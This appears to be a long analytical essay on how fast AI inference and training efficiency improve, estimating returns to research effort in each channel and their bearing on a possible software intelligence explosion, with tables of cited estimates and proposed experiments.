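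Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, much as human costs do, but expects worse returns to more compute near the limit of the model's ability. He suggests, for example, that eight times the compute might double the time horizon for work that is easy to check, which is the rate used in the power case above. At that rate, a model would need 512 times the compute per task to go from 8-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, which take a person 8 times as long. Its cost relative to a person would rise 64-fold, and the 20 million researchers would fall to about 310,000. If a better model's costs instead stayed proportional to task length up to 64 hours, the developer could do the longer tasks and keep all 20 million.

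He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this better kind, with some exceptions, such as the work that brought AI to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. Ord replied to Greenblatt that METR's curves look different from the invented ones. At low budgets, the time horizon of some models seemed to grow as fast as the fifth power of compute, and newer models did not always do better than older ones at the same cost.

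Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when someone stops an agent early, not the best performance available at that cost. An agent that expects a large budget may leave essential parts of the work until the end, so it scores badly if the budget runs out sooner. Ord agreed this was a good point. To settle the question, METR or another evaluator would have to tell agents their budget in advance, tune them for it and record the cost as a share of what a person would charge.

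## Measured declines in running cost and in training compute

Forethought assumed that both kinds of efficiency double every six months, a value between two very different rates. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level was falling 2.8-fold a year, while the price of running one was falling about tenfold a year. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first measures operations and the second measures dollars, and prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Estimates of efficiency progress vary tenfold between sources, which Tadepalli calls the widest disagreement over any input to his model.

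### The price of a fixed score

Most studies of running cost track fixed-performance inference cost, the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues measured it in March 2025 for six benchmarks and about three years of models. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were all in the most recent year, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

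Cottier and colleagues tracked the price per million tokens, which can mislead when some models generate many more tokens than others. This is a serious problem with reasoning models. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it generates five times as many per question, the price of an answer has only halved.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead measures the cost of reaching a given score. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, that cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) breaks that figure down by subject, with the cost falling 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

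How fast the price falls also depends on how long ago AI first reached the score. The price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. If so, part of the early fall reflects a shrinking premium rather than a drop in the compute needed.

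List prices fall much more slowly when model ability isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, compares GPT-3's price of $60 per million tokens in June 2020 with the $0.10 that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost in February 2025. This is a 600-fold fall, or about 4-fold a year. The median price in the study fell at about the same rate, from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Prices for flagship, mid-priced and economy models followed very different paths, and the study marks a break in the trend in May 2024. A study that starts in 2022 therefore covers a different market from one that starts in 2024.

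### From price to compute

To compare running with training, researchers have to convert prices into amounts of compute. The price of a task is the product of three factors:

price = markup × cost per operation × operations per task

The markup is the seller's price divided by its cost. The cost per operation depends mostly on hardware. Better models and better software for running them mainly reduce the number of operations.

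Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the three. They collected the lowest token prices that any provider charged between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Their largest sample, for GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of the benchmark run) = a + b × performance + g × time

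Performance is the score on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient g gives the yearly change in price for a given score. The main results include only models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any model both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

The price of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On mock versions of the AIME, a mathematics contest, it fell 11.7-fold a year (interval 5.3 to 26). For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate used only 13 frontier data points, and its interval was wide enough to include no progress.

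To remove the markup, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Providers of these models compete to sell the same product, so their prices should not be much higher than the cost of the chips. The researchers then divided the resulting price decline by the yearly fall in hardware costs.

| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
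| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Part attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part attributed to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remaining fall in compute per task | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90 percent interval for the remaining fall | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The raw rates differ by more than a factor of two, but the corrected rates are nearly the same. The correction for competition is the less certain of the two corrections because it assumes that open and proprietary models improve at the same technical rate. If proprietary developers found better ways to train small models for mathematics, the correction would count that progress as a shrinking markup. Without this correction, the AIME figure would be 8.2-fold a year.

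The hardware correction looks slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they take hardware costs for a given performance to fall 30 percent a year. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies dividing by 1.3. The remaining falls would then be by factors of about 3.5 and 3.6.

Performance per dollar may not reflect how well newer chips suit inference, which could cause a larger error in the opposite direction. For example, if better hardware had cut the cost of inference by a further 1.5-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, the decline due to software would be 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

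The measured rate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models instead of only those on the frontier, the hardware-corrected rate dropped to 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA-Diamond, where a rate below 1 means that a given score took slightly more compute each year. They note that developers also optimize for speed and for other abilities. The frontier is the more relevant sample for an automated research workforce, since a developer would use the cheapest model that could do the work. But a model can reach the frontier because its developer tuned it for that kind of test, so the frontier rate may overstate progress on research.

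One physical measurement supports a lower rate. A study of energy use by Saad-Falcon and others found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as similar to their own result of about threefold a year, but a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

Applying the same corrections to Roodman's 13-fold rate gives a fall in compute of about 4- to 8-fold a year, depending on which benchmark is used to correct for competition. The conversion is rough because his data cover other benchmarks and a longer period. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, notes that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall in price may be a growing subsidy.

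Companies giving up a premium does not fully explain the steep early price falls. In *The Price of Progress*, prices for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Open-weight models show the same pattern, even though their providers have little pricing power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible causes. Both would reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, but using either requires training a new model.

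The price of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. The rates of decline above therefore don't apply to the best available AI, and a developer that always used its newest model for research would not have seen its running costs fall.

### Training compute for a fixed loss

The 2.8-fold rate for training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models to estimate how the compute needed to reach a given loss changed between 2012 and 2023. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, and the total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold.

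Historical data make it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because the developers with the best methods also tended to use the most compute. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could cut the total gain from algorithms by about a factor of ten. The yearly gain would then be about a factor of 2.2.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small modern transformers, then removed improvements such as newer activation functions and normalization methods, and measured how much more compute the weakened models needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining such gains from separate papers would exaggerate progress, because the improvements overlap. Multiplying the individual gains over an older kind of network predicted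 a 21.7-fold total gain, but the combined system achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

The older network was an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. Its disadvantage grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolation gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and about 350 at 2023 budgets.

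The team's estimate for the whole period from 2012 to 2023 is the product of three gains:

- **352-fold** from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- **3.7-fold** from the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data
- **2.6-fold** from all the improvements whose value does not depend on scale

Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total might be just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

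These results are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to runs about a million times as large, so the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The experiments also leave out better training data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), which could explain some of the gap with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate. Part of the difference in yearly rates is arithmetic, since a 22,000-fold increase over the same eleven years is 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.8.

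Scale dependence matters for a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips is fixed. Between 2017 and 2023, the transformer's estimated advantage rose from 77-fold to 352-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, only because developers trained larger models. Historical estimates of algorithmic progress include that rise, but a developer whose training runs had stopped growing would not get it. If its researchers discovered another design whose advantage grows with scale, the developer would immediately get a large gain at its existing scale, but that gain would not grow further.

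Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow, staying at a factor of two. A developer that already uses transformers cannot get the growth measured against the LSTM again.

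### OpenAI's record of falling loss

The experiments cover methods only up to 2023. More recent data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

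Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Across 13 models, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Training efficiency may not have sped up by the same factor. A developer can reduce loss with better methods or with more chips, and the record does not show how much each contributed. Even the estimated growth in effective training compute (C), which combines the two, depends on an unknown floor, the loss that no amount of training can get below. The table assumes, as *Neural Scaling Universality* does, that the loss above the floor is proportional to 1 ÷ C^(1/6), and it starts from a loss of 0.9.

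| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at the old pace | Yearly growth at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 19 times |

The new pace could therefore mean almost anything from modest to extremely fast growth. But effective training compute in the industry was growing more than tenfold a year, so the old pace of 1.2- to 1.4-fold suggests that OpenAI put little of it into pretraining the models it released. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

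In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a jump in the pace of research. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and used chips it had been unable to exploit. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten once the backlog runs out. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the flat stretch well.

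The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the record may not correct for this. A model that predicts longer tokens has a higher loss per token, so an uncorrected change could hide progress. The test sample is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, although Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

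A second company's record could help show whether the break is specific to OpenAI. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

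In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than lower loss. The result may not carry over to proprietary models, but it suggests that rates based on loss, including the 2.8-fold and 2.1-fold estimates, leave out much of what training now contributes.

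Broader measures of ability give faster gains in training efficiency. The 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example equals a 6.3-fold gain per year.

### Comparing like with like

OpenAI's image-recognition results are the cleanest comparison because they measure compute at a fixed accuracy in both channels. Running compute fell 18-fold and training compute fell 44-fold. These are annual rates of 1.8-fold and 1.7-fold, so running compute fell only slightly faster. Neither figure includes the effects of prices, markups or cheaper chips.

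The table puts the main rates in the same unit, the factor by which the price or the compute falls in a year.

| Measure | Held fixed | Period | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token (Cottier and colleagues) | GPT-4's score on science questions | Three years to early 2025 | 40 times | 9 to 900 across milestones |
| Price per score (Roodman) | Scores on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13 times | 7 to 19 across subjects |
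| Price per benchmark run (*The Price of Progress*) | Science or mathematics score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 to 11.7 times | 2.4 to 26 |
| Running compute, language models (*The Price of Progress*) | Science or mathematics score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2 to 3.3 times | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| Running compute, image recognition (OpenAI) | Accuracy | 2012 to 2017 | 1.8 times | One comparison |
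| Training compute, language models (Ho and colleagues) | Loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Training compute, language models (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | Loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | 1.3 for small training runs |
| Training compute, image recognition (OpenAI) | Accuracy | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | One comparison |

The price of running models has clearly fallen faster than the compute needed to train them, but most of the gap disappears when both declines are measured in compute. For language models, running compute has fallen about 3.2-fold a year and training compute between 2.1- and 2.8-fold. The uncertainty in either figure is larger than the difference between them. The two figures also cover periods that do not overlap, so even a real difference could reflect faster progress across the field after 2023.

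The remaining comparison still favors running in two ways. First, prices fall when engineers keep the chips busier, and dividing by the cost of hardware doesn't remove that gain. Training studies count operations, so they miss equivalent gains, such as those from FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Second, training studies rely on loss, while running studies use benchmark scores, which also benefit from reinforcement learning. Running compute has fallen more slowly than the 6.3-fold rate for training.

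Much of the fall in running compute also comes from better training. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model whose price changed after release, so the decline in prices comes almost entirely from new models replacing old ones. Companies may be running existing models more efficiently and keeping the savings as profit, but this would not show up in prices.

Runtime efficiency alone improves at a modest rate once training gains are removed to avoid counting them twice. Suppose running compute falls 3.2-fold a year and training efficiency rises 2.8-fold. If the conversion exponent c is 0.5, the training gain accounts for a 1.7-fold fall in running compute, and runtime efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year. If c is 1, runtime efficiency improves only 1.1-fold. Any growth in the physical compute used to train small models would lower both estimates of runtime efficiency growth.

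With training efficiency rising 6.3-fold a year, a c of 0.5 leaves a 1.3-fold yearly gain in runtime efficiency. A c of 1 would mean that developers were getting worse at running a given model. That is implausible, so either c is below about 0.6 or at least one of the central estimates is wrong. A c of 1 is just possible at the top of the interval for running compute, which is 6.8-fold on GPQA-Diamond. A takeoff model with a separate runtime term should therefore start from an improvement of perhaps 1.1- to 1.9-fold a year, with wide error bars, instead of the 13-fold fall in prices.

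## Returns to research effort in each channel

Efficiency can improve quickly because the research is easy or because the number of researchers is growing fast. On a fixed stock of chips, whether progress can keep accelerating depends on which of these is the cause. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers. Suppose training efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers working on it doubles every six months. Then r is 0.5. If runtime efficiency doubles every two years while the number of researchers working on it doubles every three years, r is 1.5, which is three times as high even though runtime efficiency is improving more slowly.

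### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r follows from the law of motion, which makes the growth rate of software equal to A^(−β) × E^λ. If software and research input both grow steadily, this product has to stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. Therefore:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

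In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill apply this to OpenAI after late 2022. They use continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly factors:

1. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, a rate of 0.85. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, a rate of 1.3.
2. Compute accounted for roughly 59 to 75 percent of research spending, so compute gets a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33. Research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15.
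3. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, a rate of 1.1.
4. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

Dividing by staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29, so counting compute as an input is enough to move it across the threshold.

The efficiency figure matters just as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a threefold yearly gain is too conservative an estimate. Its best guess is tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. In the same calculation, a tenfold gain gives an r of 2.0, and the ends of the interval give 0.6 and 3.4.

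### Computer chess and the fuller method

Division can also fail when the data are good, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's developers test every proposed change on a shared platform, so the number of tests per day is a record of research input. The paper measures efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing speed, with about 99 rating points counting as one doubling.

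Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. This calculation assumes that a constant level of research would produce no steady growth. But a young project can improve for years without adding anyone, because it still has easy improvements to find, and dividing the rates counts all of that progress as a result of growth in research. If testing had not grown at all, r would have been infinite.

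The fuller method uses the whole history instead of two averages:

1. Solving the law of motion shows that, over any period, A^β rises in proportion to the sum of (research input)^λ over that period.
2. A random term allows for luck, including sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network.
3. For any values of λ and β, the equation then gives a probability for the observed record, which has 255 data points. The estimate is the pair of values that makes the record most likely.

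This gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With that r, testing that grew 23 percent a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Most of the 55 percent came from Stockfish's favorable starting point.

The method can also show that a dataset contains little information. In the US economy, research input and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data held about as much information on λ and β as three independent years. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for chess, but volunteers may have joined because progress looked promising, and correcting for this could change the result.

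Most AI fields have no detailed record of efficiency, only an average growth rate. For these, Erdil and colleagues start from broad assumptions under which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, then narrow the range using the growth rate and the number of people publishing in the field. Ho and Whitfill use the same approach but count papers instead of people. The table gives median estimates of r, with 90 percent intervals in brackets except for chess.

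| Field | What the researchers reduce | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running time | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | |
| Logic-problem solvers | Running time | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | |
| Linear programming | Running time | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | Training examples | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | Between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
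| Language models | Training compute | | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

Only two of these intervals lie entirely above 1. All of the intervals reflect uncertainty within the model, but not the chance that the model or the data are wrong.

The data constrain the separate values of λ and β even less. For computer vision, λ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. But Chan and colleagues' 17-month example uses a λ of 1.40. If λ were 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and r stayed the same, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

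### Returns to runtime research on its own

None of these estimates measures how quickly research reduces the compute needed to run a given language model. The AI estimates concern training, and Erdil and colleagues' running-time estimates, which range from 0.83 to 3.54, concern other kinds of software. The high figure for logic-problem solvers is also weakly supported, because its two-year doubling time comes from a study's general statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The chess record includes some training progress, since Stockfish's neural network had to be trained to evaluate positions before it could strengthen the program.

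An explosion model most directly needs an estimate of how research effort raises the amount of research a chip can do, and that estimate is missing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that the threshold of 1 may not apply to the vision and reinforcement learning figures, because neither measures how much research a chip can do. Chan and colleagues likewise say that runtime efficiency corresponds most directly to the number of automated researchers.

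A single improvement can have very different effects on the two channels. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability. According to Epoch AI, it needed 3 percent of the larger model's training compute and had 40 percent fewer parameters. That is about five doublings of training efficiency but less than one of runtime efficiency. The training figure leaves out the compute for the larger model.

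Davidson and Houlden estimate returns for runtime efficiency in an appendix. They start from the vision estimate of 1.4 and cut it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency should reduce the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, since developers have other ways to save runtime compute, such as removing parameters from a finished model or storing results for reuse.

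This range comes from converting a training estimate, so it cannot show whether returns to runtime research differ from those to training research. It also includes the runtime compute saved by better training, so a takeoff model that used it for the runtime channel and then added a full training term would count those savings twice. The range leaves out discounts that Davidson and Houlden apply to their main estimate for a fixed supply of chips. Applying them in full would reduce the range to between 0.4 and 0.8.

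In OpenAI's image-recognition results, running and training compute fell at almost the same rate, which allows a rough comparison within one field. If research input also grew equally fast for both, the two measured returns were almost the same. But the fall in running compute included gains from training. With a conversion exponent c of 0.5, runtime research alone would have had a little over half the returns of training research, and with a c of 1 it would have had almost no returns.

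A similar calculation is possible for language models, using the rates of decline from the previous section and Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

| Measure | Yearly gain | r, dividing by staff growth | r, dividing by growth in staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running compute for a fixed score | 3.2 times | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Training efficiency | 2.8 times | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| Runtime efficiency alone, if c is 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.76 | 0.56 |
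| Runtime efficiency alone, if c is 1 | 1.1 times | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If the two channels multiply, the top row is the one to compare with 1, because it already combines both. It is close to Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07. Returns to runtime research alone are below 1 in every case, which suggests that it could not sustain an explosion without gains in training efficiency.

But the evidence for this is weak. The interval for the yearly fall in running compute on science questions is 1.5- to 6.8-fold, so the staff-based figure in the top row could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3. The training rate also covers an earlier period than the staff data, and the calculation assumes that the teams working on each kind of efficiency grew as fast as the whole company. Simple division also has the same weakness here as it did for chess.

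### Biases in the estimates

**Growth in compute inflates estimates of the returns to training-efficiency research.** Researchers had more chips for experiments every year, and some of their methods pay off only in larger training runs. An estimate that counts only people or papers as inputs attributes all of the resulting progress to them. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research depends on labor and compute in proportion to what companies spend on them, holding compute fixed cuts the estimated returns, r, to a third. Their language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and their other estimates also drop below 1.

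The same bias is probably smaller for runtime research. An engineer who speeds up an existing model can test the change by running the model, without a new training run. This applies only to measurements on a fixed model, because records of falling prices also include the effect of training small models on more chips.

Most estimates of training efficiency leave out post-training, which makes training returns look too low. Measures of running cost mostly avoid this problem because they use benchmark scores, but they may overstate runtime returns if developers tune their models for the benchmarks.

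Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research labor, and the error can go either way. Language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information between layers that came largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers misses the people who developed it. Ho and Whitfill think that including more academic research would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. They also note the counterargument that ideas from outside the companies may often fail at the scale of frontier models.

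Paper counts may be even less informative for runtime research, because much of the work is engineering that companies have little reason to publish. If the number of engineers doing this work has grown faster than the number of papers, runtime returns are lower than estimated.

Davidson and Houlden give rough estimates for several of these corrections. The last column covers how far each would apply to runtime efficiency measured on a fixed model.

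| Step | r after the step | Relevance to runtime efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Start with training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | A direct runtime estimate would replace it |
| Count better researchers as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 | None |
| Add post-training improvements | 4 | Only those that make a finished model cheaper to run |
| Stop growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Probably smaller, since tests need less compute |
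| Stop growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Probably smaller |
| Allow for research getting harder before full automation | 1.2 | Applies, by an unknown amount |

The second step depends on Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate, which counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies. If the exchange rate were one, the same steps would end at 0.6. The median is therefore above 1 only because they think better researchers are worth much more than the same gain in numbers.

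The fifth step may understate the pace of progress. It replaces a nine-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16-month figure for image recognition, which tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. That compute shrank as methods improved, so the 16-month figure does not measure progress at a fixed hardware scale either. Davidson and Houlden say that progress at a fixed scale might be slightly faster.

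The final range, 0.4 to 3.6, is the median of 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. About 60 percent of the probability lies above 1, but the width of the range is a judgment about how wrong the whole chain of reasoning might be.

### How far each channel can run

Returns cannot stay above 1 forever, because efficiency has a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limit when AI first automates all AI research. They reach this range by comparing AI with human learning.

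A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, a person learns with 10,000 times less compute. Allowing for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

They then estimate how much more efficient learning could be than it is in people:

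| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
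| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then add the gap between AI and people.

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. By that rule, a smaller network trained on far more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less training compute. But the compute-optimal network for that amount of compute would have only about 500 million parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. A network that small seems unlikely to match a human expert, so the rule probably does not extend that far. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow different scaling laws and call the distance to the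 limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

Such large gains have little historical precedent. The largest gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. They also note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

Runtime efficiency may have much less room to improve. The comparison with human learning doesn't add any, because Davidson and Houlden assume that the first automated researcher already does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. Their range also describes how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. They think the limit on reducing compute at a fixed ability could be much closer, since no one could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to process a single token.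 Improving runtime efficiency also means using less compute for the same ability, so it may face a similar limit.

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability, and the brain is a poor guide to it. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates ten tokens a second uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 500 times less than the estimate of 10^15 for a brain. Such a model can already do some, but not all, expert work.

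The nearer limit can end an explosion long before the other channel reaches its own limit. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero at the limit, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. That sixth is one to three orders of magnitude.

We can apply the same rule to each channel separately. In the earlier example, r_runtime is 0.6, r_training is 0.5 and c is 1, so the sum starts at 1.1. If both channels are 11 orders of magnitude from their limits and improve together, progress stops accelerating after each has improved tenfold. If runtime efficiency is instead only three orders of magnitude from its limit, acceleration stops after each has improved about 2.6-fold.

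### Experiments and records that could separate the returns

Records like Stockfish's would help estimate the returns to research effort in each channel. An AI company could keep one finished model unchanged and log its compute use per token each time engineers improve the software that runs it. For training, the company could log the compute needed to reach a fixed set of scores. Both records would need to include the staff hours, AI labor and experiment compute that went into each kind of work.

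Suppose cumulative work on runtime efficiency rises fourfold while compute per token falls to a third. Efficiency has then doubled about 1.6 times for two doublings of effort, so r_runtime is about 0.8. If cumulative work on training rises eightfold while training compute falls to a quarter, r_training is about 0.67. With c at 0.5, r_runtime + c × r_training is about 1.13, slightly above the threshold. Monthly data would let analysts use the fuller method and avoid the error that came from dividing doublings in the chess case.

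Companies have begun to publish more about how AI affects their research. In July 2026, two METR researchers welcomed these releases but said companies could disclose much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists, lists requests for data. Outside researchers now have to assemble such data themselves. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a dataset of research labor and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Dividing those inputs between training and runtime work would be a large step toward estimating the returns in each channel separately.

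Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves AI software, which would help separate the effects of research labor and growing compute. They also suggest measuring how much progress comes from better data and testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The data experiments matter mostly for the training channel, because better data alone may not make a model smaller.

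Teams of AI agents could extend these experiments to both channels. An evaluator could ask some teams to make a fixed model run faster and others to reduce the compute needed to train a small model, giving every team the same labor and compute budget. Repeating the test with larger budgets would show how quickly the gains in each channel shrink.

The experiment could make the research look too easy, because the agents may already know published solutions. The starting software also contains years of earlier work, so doubling the hours in the experiment would not double cumulative research effort. An evaluator would have to estimate that earlier effort to calculate r.

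Small experiments also cannot show whether an improvement works in a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this directly takes as much compute as the run itself, and few organizations have that much. Runtime improvements are easier to study at scale, because an outside team can measure them on a large open-weight model without training it.

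## Retraining delays and experiment compute

In the law of motion, every software gain takes effect as soon as researchers find it. This is nearly true of runtime gains, because a developer can install faster code for a model that is already running and have more automated researchers the same day. But a gain in pretraining efficiency doesn't affect the automated workforce until a new training run finishes.

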